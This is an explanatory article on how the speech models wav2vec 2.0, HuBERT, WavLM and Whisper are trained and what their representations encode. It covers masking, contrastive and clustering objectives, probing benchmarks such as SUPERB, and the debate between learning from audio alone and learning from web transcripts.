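# Self-supervised and weakly supervised speech models: what wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper are trained to do and what their representations encode

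## The four models, their training data and how representations are tested

wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper are neural networks that convert recorded speech into sequences of vectors, meaning lists of numbers from which other software can work out what someone said, who said it, or in what mood. Facebook AI released wav2vec 2.0 in 2020 and HuBERT in 2021, Microsoft released WavLM in 2021, and OpenAI released Whisper in 2022. The first three learned from audio alone: the training procedure hid stretches of a recording, and the network had to predict something about the hidden part. This is self-supervised training, because the prediction targets come from the audio itself. Whisper learned by predicting the text that accompanied audio on the web. This is weakly supervised training, because the transcripts were found, and vary in quality, where ordinary supervised training uses text that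 people made and checked for the purpose. What a model has to predict, and gets corrected on, is its training signal.

Researchers still use these four model families, although none is new. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) examines nine encoders of up to 7 billion parameters, all trained with the method of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM, or with a combination of methods. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes wav2vec 2.0 as the most widely used model of its kind today. For transcription, OpenAI now sells better models than Whisper. GPT-Transcribe, launched in July 2026, has an error rate of 19.27% on 22 languages of Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, compared with 40.37% for Whisper, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026).

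### From sound wave to vectors

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements, 16,000 per second for all four models. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) first shortens this list with seven convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters along the waveform. Each layer keeps only every fifth or every second position, and together they turn every 320 measurements into one vector. This gives one vector every 20 milliseconds, and each such time step is called a frame. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) and *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) use the same arrangement.

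Whisper starts from a spectrogram instead. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, used a fixed formula to compute the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Two small convolutional layers then halve the rate, so Whisper also has one frame every 20 milliseconds. It processes 30 seconds of audio, or 1,500 frames, at a time.

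At this point each frame's vector reflects only about 25 milliseconds of sound in wav2vec 2.0, which is too short to identify the word being spoken. A stack of Transformer layers adds context. Each layer recomputes every frame's vector using information from all the other frames, so in higher layers a frame's vector can depend on the whole sentence. The smaller version of wav2vec 2.0, Base, has 12 of these layers and vectors of 768 numbers; the Large version has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. A ten-second clip enters Base as 160,000 measurements and comes out of every layer as roughly 500 vectors. The vectors that a layer produces for a recording are a representation of it, so one model provides a dozen or more representations of the same clip. In their review, *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2022) noted that hidden layers often suit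 a task better than the output layer.

The encoder is the part of a model that turns audio into vectors. wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM consist almost entirely of an encoder, and the small parts that make the training predictions can be removed after training. Whisper also has a decoder, a second Transformer with as many layers as the encoder. The decoder generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from the encoder's vectors and the text it has already generated. Training adjusts Whisper's encoder only through the effect its vectors have on this text.

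### Why people reuse an encoder

Pretraining is the long first round of training, done before a particular task is chosen, and it takes a lot of computation. Baevski and colleagues ran 128 graphics processors for 5.2 days to pretrain their Large model on their bigger collection of audio. Labelled speech is also scarce. Baevski and colleagues noted that speech recognisers of the time needed thousands of hours of transcribed speech, which do not exist for the vast majority of the world's nearly 7,000 languages. Hsu and colleagues added that many dialects have no standard spelling in which to transcribe them. If one laboratory pretrains an encoder and publishes it, everyone else can start with an encoder that already separates speech sounds well and use their few labelled recordings for the task itself.

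Fine-tuning continues training the encoder on labelled examples of one task, which changes its weights. Alternatively, the encoder can be frozen, so that its weights stay fixed and only a small model on top of it is trained.

Baevski and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 for transcription with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), and Hsu and colleagues did the same with HuBERT. In CTC, a new output layer gives each frame a probability for every letter and for a "blank". Merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks turns a frame-by-frame sequence into text. Training raises the combined probability of all the sequences that produce the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark when each letter begins.

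The usual score for transcription is word error rate (WER), the number of words the system substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. Suppose the reference is "she put the red kettle on the stove", which has eight words, and the system outputs "so she put the red cattle on stove". It inserted "so", substituted "cattle" for "kettle" and deleted the second "the". That makes three errors in eight words, a WER of 37.5%. Because insertions count as errors, WER can exceed 100%, as it does for Whisper's smallest version on Telugu (105.1%).

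WER also counts trivial differences as errors, such as "do n't" for "don't". This affects Whisper in particular, because it was not trained on the spelling conventions of the dataset used to test it. Radford and colleagues therefore wrote a program that standardises both texts before errors are counted, which cut the WER by up to half on several datasets. They warned that they had developed the program by looking at Whisper's output, and so might have fitted it to Whisper's style. WERs for Whisper and another model are comparable only if the texts were standardised in the same way for both.

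### How researchers test a representation

WER measures how accurately a finished system transcribes speech. To find out what an encoder's vectors contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as the speaker, emotion or speech sound from the frozen encoder's output. *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known collection of such tests, with ten tasks on speech content, speakers, meaning and emotion. The fullest account of the benchmark, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), covers 33 models and 15 tasks, including translation, separating two overlapping voices and transcribing speech unlike that in the training data. A later survey of evaluation methods, *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (2025), still lists SUPERB as the general benchmark for frozen speech models.

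The protocol is the same for every model. The experimenter freezes the encoder, runs the task's recordings through it and collects the vectors from all its layers. For each frame $t$, a weighted sum mixes them into one vector:

$$\tilde{h}_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l \, h_t^{l}, \qquad \alpha_l \ge 0, \quad \sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l = 1$$

Here $h_t^l$ is the vector from layer $l$, and $\alpha_l$ is that layer's share of the mixture. A small task model, called the head, takes the mixture as input. The head and the shares are trained together, separately for each task. In the 2021 version, the head is a single linear layer for phoneme recognition (labelling the speech sounds), keyword spotting, speaker identification, intent classification and emotion recognition. For transcription, it is a two-layer recurrent network trained with CTC. Freezing was mostly a practical choice, because fine-tuning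 a Large model takes four to eight graphics processors for each task, whereas any SUPERB head can be trained on one.

In most cases the weighted sum of the layers does as well as the last layer alone or better, and sometimes a single well-chosen layer beats both. Chen and colleagues used the learned weights to infer where HuBERT and WavLM store different kinds of information, and concluded that the lower layers of the Base models hold speaker information and the upper layers hold content. Yang and colleagues later found that the layer with the largest weight is not always the one that performs best by itself, so claims about layers are safer when they rest on probing each layer separately.

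A good probe score shows that information can be read from a model's representations, but not that the model uses it. On SUPERB, a linear head has a phoneme error rate of 82.01% with filterbank features, a spectrogram with no learning in it, and 5.74% with wav2vec 2.0 Base features from the same recordings. The filterbank features still contain the speech sounds, since Whisper transcribes from very similar input, but the encoder puts them into a form that a linear layer can read. A linear head on wav2vec 2.0 Base also identifies the right speaker 75% of the time, but the model may not use speaker identity when it predicts hidden audio. To test this, an experimenter would have to remove speaker information from the vectors and see whether the predictions got worse.

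A low score is also ambiguous, because a more powerful head may recover information that a linear one cannot, and the ranking of models can change with the head. SUPERB also relies heavily on the audio that most of its models were trained on. Its tests of phoneme recognition, transcription, speaker diarization (who speaks when) and voice separation all use recordings from LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings that is the standard pretraining set.

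Other tests require no training. An ABX test takes two recordings of the same short sound sequence and one of a different sequence, and checks whether the encoder places the matching pair closer together. *GSLM2* (2026) applies this test to many encoders, along with a second score for whole words. Encoders also trained on transcripts could score better on words, but transcripts had mixed effects on ABX scores.

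### What each model trained on

| | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | WavLM | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year, developer | 2020, Facebook AI | 2021, Facebook AI | 2021, Microsoft | 2022, OpenAI |
| Input | waveform | waveform | waveform | spectrogram |
| Target | the right code for a masked frame, among wrong ones from the same recording | the hidden unit (cluster label) of a masked frame | the hidden unit of the original speech at a masked frame, with a second voice or noise added to some inputs | the transcript, or an English translation |
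| Hours and source of audio | 960 (LibriSpeech) or 53,200 (LibriVox) | 960 (LibriSpeech) or 60,000 (Libri-Light) | Base: 960 (LibriSpeech). Base+ and Large: 94,000 (Libri-Light, GigaSpeech, VoxPopuli) | 680,000 (web audio with transcripts) |
| Languages | English | English | English | English and 96 others |
| Parameters | 95M, 317M | 95M, 317M, 964M | 95M (Base, Base+), 317M (Large) | 39M, 74M, 244M, 769M, 1,550M |

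LibriSpeech and Libri-Light both come from LibriVox, a project in which volunteers read copyright-free books aloud. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT therefore learned from people reading prose, one at a time and mostly in quiet surroundings. So did WavLM Base, but WavLM Base+ and Large trained on a broader mixture of 94,000 hours: 60,000 from Libri-Light, 10,000 from GigaSpeech (audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube) and 24,000 from VoxPopuli (European Parliament recordings). Audiobooks still make up almost two thirds of this mixture. Writers often overlook the difference and describe all the self-supervised models as trained only on read audiobooks. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, for example, picks checkpoints with comparable training data but counts VoxPopuli as a version of LibriVox.

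Whisper's 680,000 hours of training data include 117,000 hours in languages other than English and 125,000 hours of foreign speech paired with English translations, which leaves about 438,000 hours of English. A later version used a different training set, with 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours transcribed by an earlier Whisper model, according to the model card of OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3*. The faster "turbo" version has 4 decoder layers instead of 32, according to the card of OpenAI's *whisper large v3 turbo*, but keeps all the encoder layers.

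### Why the released models cannot settle the question

Comparing the released models does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because the models also differ in recordings, hours, languages and architecture. For example, HuBERT Large and Whisper Medium both have encoders with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. If Whisper's vectors were more robust to noise, its training on transcripts might be the cause. However, the cause might also be its spectrogram input or its training audio, which came from across the web, covered 97 languages and ran to about eleven times as many hours as HuBERT's.

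The Base versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM were trained on the same 960 hours of audio and have almost the same number of parameters. Chen and colleagues call the comparison between them fair, but it covers only self-supervised objectives and includes no model trained on transcripts. WavLM Base and Base+ have the same architecture, but comparing them does not isolate the effect of the recordings, because Base+ also trained for 1 million steps rather than 400,000, learned from hidden units supplied by a later HuBERT, and had background noise in some of its inputs where Base had only second voices.

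*The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing* (2026) gives an idea of what a proper test requires. A single setting switches the objective while the encoder, data pipeline and random starting points stay the same, and the main comparison is repeated over ten starting points. But the experiment is small. The encoder has 7.1 million parameters and its main training set is 177 hours of speech addressed to children, so the results may not carry over to models of Whisper's size.

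There are three competing views of how best to train speech models. Hsu and colleagues argue that training without transcripts gives a more general representation, because text leaves out much of what a recording contains, such as the voice, the emotion and the hesitations. Radford and colleagues argue that training a model to predict text from a very large and varied body of audio makes it more useful, because it then works on unfamiliar recordings without fine-tuning. The third view is that the range of voices, rooms and noise in the training audio matters more than what the model is trained to predict. It builds on the complaint by Chen and colleagues that audiobooks do not resemble the speech people need to process.

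## The case for learning from audio alone: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM

Hsu and colleagues argue for self-supervised training on the grounds that transcripts leave out information in the audio. They say a model that learns from audio alone has to encode more of the signal, which makes its vectors suitable for more tasks. Before HuBERT, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) had already noted in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* that features which help to transcribe speech may be less suited to identifying speakers or musical genres.

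The rest of the case is practical, because Hsu and colleagues call the time it takes to collect labels the real bottleneck for the industry. The usual response to the shortage of transcribed speech had been pseudo-labelling, in which a "teacher" model learns from a little transcribed speech and transcribes a lot more, and a "student" model learns from the teacher's output. Hsu and colleagues object that the student can only imitate the teacher, and that everything it learns serves a single task. Results in 2020 supported learning from audio alone. With 100 hours of transcribed speech and the remaining 860 hours of LibriSpeech as plain audio, the best pseudo-labelling system had a WER of 4.2% on LibriSpeech's easier test set ("clean") and 8.6% on its harder one ("other"). Baevski and colleagues reached 2.3% and 5.0% in a comparable setup. The two methods can also be combined, and systems that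 used both did better than HuBERT when all 960 hours had transcripts.

The targets that HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are trained to predict can hold ten to twenty times as much information as a phonetic transcription, but well under 1% as much as the recording. One second of 16-bit audio takes 256,000 bits to store. A phonetic transcription of the same second takes about 39 bits, according to *Vector-quantized neural networks for acoustic unit discovery in the ZeroSpeech 2020 challenge* (van Niekerk, Nortje and Kamper, 2020). HuBERT's target is one of 500 labels for each of 50 frames, which comes to at most 448 bits per second, and the limit for wav2vec 2.0 is about 830. Which information the targets contain depends on how each model makes them.

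### wav2vec 2.0: telling the right target from wrong ones

During pretraining, wav2vec 2.0's convolutional layers produce a sequence of frame vectors, which goes into the Transformer with large parts masked. The full sequence, without masking, also goes into a quantiser, which makes the targets.

For the masking, the training program picks 6.5% of the frames at random as starting points and masks each of them together with the nine frames that follow. Spans may overlap. A frame escapes only if none of the ten starting points that would cover it comes up, so the masked share is

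$$1 - 0.935^{10} \approx 0.49$$

The same learned vector replaces every masked frame, so it marks the frame as missing for the Transformer without carrying any information about the original audio. The average masked stretch lasts 299 milliseconds, about as long as a short word.

The masked stretches have to be long because sound changes little in 20 milliseconds. If the program masked single frames, the model could fill each one in from its neighbours without learning anything about speech. Baevski and colleagues found that this task is trivial and leads to poor transcription. They tested this and other design choices on a shortened training run of the Base model, using ten hours of labels and averaging the WER over three fine-tuning runs. The standard design had a WER of 7.97%. When the model had to predict only the masked frames right next to audible ones, the WER rose to 9.53%, although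 this also left fewer predictions to learn from. van den Oord and colleagues had seen the same effect in contrastive predictive coding (CPC), the forerunner of wav2vec 2.0, which predicts upcoming frames instead of masked ones. When training covered only the next 20 milliseconds, a linear classifier on CPC's vectors identified the right speech sound 28.5% of the time, hardly better than with an untrained network (27.6%). When training covered the next 120 milliseconds, accuracy rose to 64.6%.

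The quantiser replaces each frame's vector with one from a finite set. It has two codebooks, each with 320 learned entries. It picks one entry from each, joins the two, and passes the result through a linear layer to produce the target. This method, called product quantisation, allows 320 × 320 = 102,400 different targets while storing only 640 entries. To pick an entry, the quantiser scores all 320 in a codebook with a small layer, adds random noise to the scores, and takes the highest. This choice has no usable gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth approximation, the Gumbel softmax, to update the codebooks along with the rest of the model.

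For each masked frame, the model has to tell the true target from 100 wrong ones, called distractors, which come from other masked frames in the same recording. The contrastive loss measures how well it does:

$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q} \in Q_t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the Transformer's output at the masked frame, $q_t$ is the true target, and $Q_t$ contains $q_t$ and the 100 distractors. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The temperature $\kappa$ is 0.1.

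Suppose the output has a similarity of 0.8 to the true target and 0.1 to every distractor. The true target contributes $e^{8} \approx 2981$ to the sum, and the distractors contribute $100 \times e^{1} \approx 272$. The model therefore gives the true target a probability of 2981/3253 ≈ 0.92, and the loss is −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.09. Guessing at random among the 101 candidates would give a loss of ln 101 ≈ 4.6. The low temperature is essential, because at a temperature of 1 the same similarities would give the true target a probability of only 0.02. It also lets a few close distractors dominate the loss, so training concentrates on those that are hardest to tell from the true target. If one distractor had a similarity of 0.7, the probability would fall to 0.69 and the loss would quadruple to 0.38.

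A second term, the diversity loss, keeps the quantiser from using only a few of its entries. If it did, the true target and the distractors would often be the same vector, and there would be nothing to tell apart. Let $a_v$ and $b_v$ be the average probabilities of entry $v$ in the first and the second codebook over a batch of recordings. The term is then

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \frac{1}{640} \sum_{v=1}^{320} \left( a_v \log a_v + b_v \log b_v \right)$$

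The diversity loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ is lowest when the model uses all codebook entries equally often. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_m + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_d$. Removing the diversity term raised the WER in the shortened run from 7.97% to 8.48%.

Baevski and colleagues also tried leaving out the quantiser and using the continuous vectors as targets. This made the pretraining task easier, and the model picked the right target 78% of the time instead of 62%. But after fine-tuning, the WER was worse, at 8.58%. They attribute this to details of the particular recording in the continuous targets, such as the voice and the background, which help the model pick the right target without understanding the speech. The result complicates the argument that targets taken from the audio make a model represent more of the signal, because removing this detail from the targets improved transcription. The test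 measured only WER, so it is unknown whether removing the detail also worsened performance on speaker or emotion tasks.

### Why the distractors come from the same recording

San Roman, Khentout and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Fast Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Speech Units*, say that distractors are taken from the same speaker so that the model has to use what was said. If they came from other people's recordings, the model could reject many of them by voice alone. When Baevski and colleagues replaced half of wav2vec 2.0's distractors with ones from other recordings, the WER rose from 7.97% to 8.79%.

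The mathematics of the loss points the same way. van den Oord and colleagues showed that a contrastive loss is lowest when the score for a candidate $x$, given the context $c$, is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution that the distractors come from. In wav2vec 2.0 they come from the same recording, so the denominator becomes the probability of $x$ in that recording. Anything that stays constant throughout the recording, such as the pitch range of the voice, affects the top and the bottom equally and cancels out. It seems to follow that wav2vec 2.0 gains nothing from representing a voice merely to recognise it. This is an inference, because Baevski and colleagues measured the effect of the distractors on transcription and not on speaker information.

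Although the loss does not directly reward recognising the speaker, it does not train the model to remove speaker information from its vectors either. Two people's versions of the same vowel may get different codes, in which case a model that represents the voice can predict the right code more often.

Van Niekerk and colleagues tested this directly in a related model, a version of CPC with a quantiser. They trained it on about 15 hours of English, once with distractors from a mix of speakers and once with distractors from the same speaker. A probe identified the speaker from the quantised codes with 80.3% accuracy after mixed-speaker training and 47.4% after same-speaker training. The codes from same-speaker training also separated speech sounds far better, with an ABX error of 13.4% instead of 36.2%. But speaker information was lost mainly in the quantiser. In the continuous vectors just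 before it, the choice of distractors made little difference, and the probe was still 94.9% accurate after same-speaker training. It was 99.7% accurate on a model trained the same way without a quantiser.

wav2vec 2.0 quantises only its training targets. The vectors used for other tasks are continuous, so van Niekerk and colleagues' results suggest that they should retain speaker information. A linear classifier can indeed recover this information from wav2vec 2.0 Base in most cases.

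### HuBERT: predicting imperfect labels

Hsu and colleagues thought wav2vec 2.0 was needlessly delicate to train. It needs a careful choice of distractors, an extra loss to keep the codebooks in use, and a schedule for the temperature of the Gumbel softmax. Its targets also come from the convolutional layers, so each is based on only 25 milliseconds of sound. HuBERT makes its targets in a separate step beforehand and keeps them fixed while the model trains.

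That step uses k-means, a standard clustering method that places a chosen number of centre points among the vectors and labels each vector with its nearest centre. For the first round of training, Hsu and colleagues described each frame with 39 numbers based on mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact summary of the spectrum used long before neural speech models, and sorted the frames into 100 clusters. These labels are poor, since giving every frame in a cluster the speech sound most common in that cluster would be correct for only about a third of frames.

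The program then masks about 57% of the frames, in spans of ten as in wav2vec 2.0, and the model predicts the cluster label of each masked frame. With $M$ as the set of masked frames, $z_t$ as the label of frame $t$, and $\tilde{X}$ as the masked recording, the loss is an ordinary classification loss:

$$L_m = -\sum_{t \in M} \log p(z_t \mid \tilde{X}, t)$$

After 250,000 steps, Hsu and colleagues discarded the MFCC labels. They ran the recordings through the trained model, clustered the vectors from its sixth Transformer layer into 500 groups, and used those groups as labels to train a new model, HuBERT Base, from scratch for 400,000 steps. They then trained the larger versions on labels from the ninth layer of HuBERT Base, which was effectively a third round.

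HuBERT can learn a lot from labels that are wrong two thirds of the time, and Hsu and colleagues' explanation starts with the decision to score only its predictions for masked frames. Suppose k-means puts "m" and "n" in one cluster. If the model has to label an unmasked frame, the best it can do is copy k-means, mistakes included. If the frame is the masked consonant in the middle of "summer", the model can't copy, so it has to work out the surrounding sounds and use what usually comes between them. This takes just as much work when the label stands for "m or n" as when it stands for "m". The labels therefore need to be the same each time a sound occurs, which Hsu and colleagues call consistency, as distinct from correctness.

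The HuBERT paper tests the idea by comparing pretraining with the loss on masked frames only, on all frames, and on unmasked frames only, using labels of different quality. The table gives the WER on LibriSpeech's harder development set after a short pretraining run and fine-tuning on ten hours of transcribed speech. The second column measures label quality as the share of uncertainty about the speech sound that a label removes.

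| Source of the labels | Uncertainty removed | Masked frames only | All frames | Unmasked frames only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs, 100 clusters | 24% | 17.86 | 29.57 | 96.37 |
| First-round HuBERT, 500 clusters | 64% | 11.91 | 13.47 | 23.29 |
| Second-round HuBERT, 500 clusters | 70% | 10.75 | 11.59 | 13.79 |
| Transcripts aligned to the audio | 81% | 10.38 | 9.16 | 9.79 |

The MFCC labels were useful only when the model had to predict them for masked frames. Training it to predict them only for unmasked frames gave a WER of 96.37%, compared with 17.86% for masked frames. Longer pretraining lowered the WER to 11.68%, making up for much of the labels' remaining weakness.

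Label quality also matters to HuBERT, so the claim that it depends mainly on consistency is too strong. In the masked condition, better labels always gave a lower WER, and the best results of all came from labels that a conventional speech recogniser had derived from transcripts. Because only the labels differ, the results also provide a small comparison of learning from audio and from text. For transcription, the labels from transcripts gave a WER of 9.16%, against 10.75% for the best labels from audio alone, which is a modest gap given that the audio labels needed no text.

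The training objectives of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Both compare the model's output with candidate targets using cosine similarity and a temperature of 0.1. HuBERT's candidates are all the cluster labels, while wav2vec 2.0 uses the true target and 100 distractors. In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) tested whether this difference matters. They trained HuBERT Base with a contrastive loss and with its ordinary loss, each for two rounds on LibriSpeech, and measured how strongly the vectors in each layer correlate with the speech sound, the word and the speaker.

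The choice of loss had much less effect than the training round. With either loss, the final layers of the second-round models correlated more with sounds and words, and less with speakers, than those of the first-round models. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as both rounds combined still resembled the first-round models, so extra training doesn't explain the difference. The number of clusters also increased between rounds, from 100 to 500, which could have contributed. But when Huo and Dunbar added a third round of HuBERT, again with 500 clusters, the correlation with words rose further and the correlation with speakers fell further.

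Huo and Dunbar tested only Base models, and other tasks may still reveal an effect of the loss. Even so, their result is a reason to look at the content of the labels rather than the form of the loss. They suggest that each round of training builds on whatever information the previous model emphasized. MFCCs already play down speaker information, and each LibriSpeech recording contains only one voice, so the model never has to compare voices within a recording. Repeated clustering then strengthens this bias, so HuBERT's labels move steadily towards the kind of information a transcript contains, even though the model learns from audio alone.

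### WavLM: keeping the clean target and spoiling the input

Chen and colleagues found that HuBERT is weak when several people talk at once. When they added HuBERT Base to a system that separates overlapping voices, a speech recogniser's word error rate on the separated speech fell only from 8.3% to 8.1%. They blamed HuBERT's training, which used recordings of a single speaker each and an objective that does too little to make the model tell speakers apart.

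WavLM keeps HuBERT's objective but changes the input. For one training clip in five, the training program mixes other sound into a random stretch of at most half the clip. In WavLM Base, this sound always comes from another clip. In Base+ and Large, it is background noise one time in ten, so about 18% of all clips contain a second voice and 2% contain added noise. The labels come from an earlier HuBERT model that processed the original clip, so WavLM receives the mixture but has to predict labels for the main speaker alone. The second voice can have up to three times the energy of the main one, so the model can't rely on loudness to identify whose speech the labels describe and has to use the rest of the clip, where only the main speaker talks.

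The other change concerns attention, the operation by which a Transformer layer decides how much each frame draws on every other frame. WavLM adds a term for the distance between the two frames. The weight of frame $j$ in the new vector for frame $i$ is

$$a_{ij} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + r_{i-j}\right)$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors computed from the two frames, $d_k$ is their length, and $r_{i-j}$ is the gated relative position bias. It starts from a learned number for each distance, which two gates then scale up or down depending on the content of frame $i$. Chen and colleagues reason that a distance of, say, ten frames should count differently if one of the frames is silent. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also encode position, but in a way that does not adapt to the content like this.

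This table shows the effect of removing each change in turn. All the models were trained on the same 960 hours of audio. Lower scores are better in every column except separation.

| | Diarization error (%) | Voice separation (dB gained) | Phoneme error (%) | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base | 5.88 | 9.36 | 5.41 | 6.42 |
| WavLM Base | 4.55 | 10.37 | 4.84 | 6.21 |
| WavLM Base without mixing | 6.03 | 9.91 | 4.85 | 6.08 |
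| WavLM Base without the position bias | 4.72 | 10.29 | 5.22 | 6.80 |

The mixing mostly helps the model keep two voices apart, and it accounts for nearly all the improvement in diarization. The improvement on speech content comes from the position bias. Chen and colleagues also present the mixing as a way to preserve speaker identity, but the evidence for this is thinner, because the score for identifying a single speaker hardly changed without it.

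WavLM supports the case for audio alone in one respect, since it learned about overlapping speech without transcripts. But to broaden the kinds of audio it was trained on, Chen and colleagues had to decide which ability was missing and construct a task that required it, rather than just use recordings as they found them.

### Ten minutes of transcribed speech

wav2vec 2.0 became famous for how few labels it needs. Baevski and colleagues pretrained the Large model on 53,200 hours of audiobooks and fine-tuned it on ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 short recordings). Its WER was 4.8% on LibriSpeech's test-clean set and 8.2% on test-other. (These figures are from the paper's abstract and results table, but a sentence in the text gives 5.2% and 8.6%.) HuBERT Large later reached 4.7% and 7.6% with the same ten minutes, and the HuBERT version with almost a billion parameters reached 4.6% and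 6.8%.

These numbers date from 2020 and 2021, and summaries often omit that the system also used a language model, a separate network that had learned from a large amount of text which words tend to follow each other. When the system turns the encoder's output into words, it searches for a sentence that both fits the audio and is likely in English. The next table shows the WER of wav2vec 2.0 Large with and without the language model. The last row shows the same architecture with no pretraining.

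| Transcribed speech for fine-tuning | WER without language model (clean / other) | WER with language model (clean / other) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40.2 / 38.7 | 4.8 / 8.2 |
| 1 hour | 17.2 / 20.3 | 2.9 / 5.8 |
| 10 hours | 6.3 / 10.0 | 2.6 / 4.9 |
| 100 hours | 3.1 / 6.3 | 2.0 / 4.0 |
| 960 hours | 2.2 / 4.5 | 1.8 / 3.3 |
| 960 hours, no pretraining | 3.0 / 7.7 | 2.1 / 4.6 |

With ten minutes of labels and no language model, about four words in ten are wrong. Most of the errors are spelling errors. The model wrote "al" for "all", "wil" for "will" and "crestifer frome lunden" for "christopher from london", which would be understood if read aloud. The encoder had evidently learned to distinguish the sounds of English from audio alone, but transcripts of ten minutes of speech could not teach it English spelling. In the headline result, a language model trained on text supplied the spelling.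 That result therefore shows that speech recognition can work with very little transcribed speech, but not that it can work with very little text, which matters a great deal for languages with few written sources.

The column without a language model is the better measure of what pretraining achieves. A pretrained model fine-tuned on 100 hours of labels (3.1% and 6.3%) roughly matches or beats a model trained on 960 hours without pretraining (3.0% and 7.7%). Part of the advantage comes from the 53,200 hours of additional audio. But when Baevski and colleagues pretrained the Large model on only the 960 hours of LibriSpeech and fine-tuned it on the transcripts of those recordings, its WER was 2.8% and 6.3%. This was still better than the model without pretraining, which had heard the same audio. Predicting hidden audio therefore taught the model something useful that it did not learn from the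 transcripts alone.

In all of these tests, the pretraining audio, the ten minutes of labels and the test recordings come from the same audiobook project. Results across a wider range of languages are worse. In *Joint Prediction and Denoising for Large-Scale Multilingual Self-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied WavLM's training method to 40,000 hours of speech in 136 languages. They tested the resulting model, WavLabLM, on ML-SUPERB, a multilingual counterpart of SUPERB. Its character error rate was 39.9% with ten minutes of labels in one language and 32.1% with an hour. XLS-R, a multilingual model in the wav2vec 2.0 line with more than ten times as much pretraining audio, did about the same (39.7% and 30.6%). A 40% character error rate is far worse than a 40% word error rate, because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. These results are not directly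 comparable with those on LibriSpeech, since ML-SUPERB keeps the encoder frozen, but they give little reason to think that ten minutes of labels are enough for a usable recogniser whatever the language.

### The objection that the encoder cannot transcribe

None of the three models can transcribe speech after pretraining alone, because they produce vectors or cluster labels that are not yet linked to letters. To get a transcript, users have to find transcribed recordings, fine-tune the model on them and usually add a language model. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper so that users could skip this work. If most people want text from speech, a model that predicts text from the start seems the more sensible product.

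Those who favour audio alone reply, first, that fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining and needs few labels. Baevski and colleagues hoped this would bring speech recognition to many more of the world's languages and dialects. The argument is convincing for English audiobooks, but the results on ML-SUPERB weaken it for the languages that were supposed to benefit most.

The other reply is that transcription is only one use of speech. Chen and colleagues point out that many other tasks also lack labelled data, and that pretraining a separate model for each would take too many resources. The objection is much weaker for tasks such as identifying speakers or separating voices. These need a small task-specific model on top of the encoder anyway, so starting from a model that can already produce text would not save developers that work.

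Fine-tuning can also make a model fit its training examples too closely, a problem the replies do not address. Chen and colleagues saw this when they used WavLM Base+ to separate overlapping voices. They trained on artificial mixtures and tested on recordings from a real meeting room. With the encoder frozen, the average WER was 7.4%. When they trained the encoder too, it fitted the artificial mixtures better, but the WER in the meeting room rose to 8.2%, almost as high as without a pretrained encoder.

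## The case for learning from transcripts: Whisper

The argument for Whisper starts from this same weakness of fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues accept that wav2vec 2.0 and similar models have excellent encoders, but these models lack an equally good decoder, so they need fine-tuning, which takes skill. They also consider fine-tuning risky, because a network readily picks up patterns that raise its score on one dataset but don't hold elsewhere. In their example from image recognition, fine-tuning a model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2% but did not improve its average accuracy on the same objects in seven other photo collections.

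The usual tests of speech recognisers hide this problem. Developers train a model on LibriSpeech, test it on other LibriSpeech recordings, and compare its error rate with that of people who have never practised on the dataset. By 2021 the lowest WER on the clean test set was 1.4%, against 5.8% for people, yet models trained on LibriSpeech still made far more errors than people on recordings from other sources. Radford and colleagues argue that the two figures measure different abilities, since the speech was unfamiliar to the people but the models had been trained on speech of the same kind. They wanted a recogniser that works "out of the box", so they tested Whisper zero-shot, meaning on datasets not used in its training.

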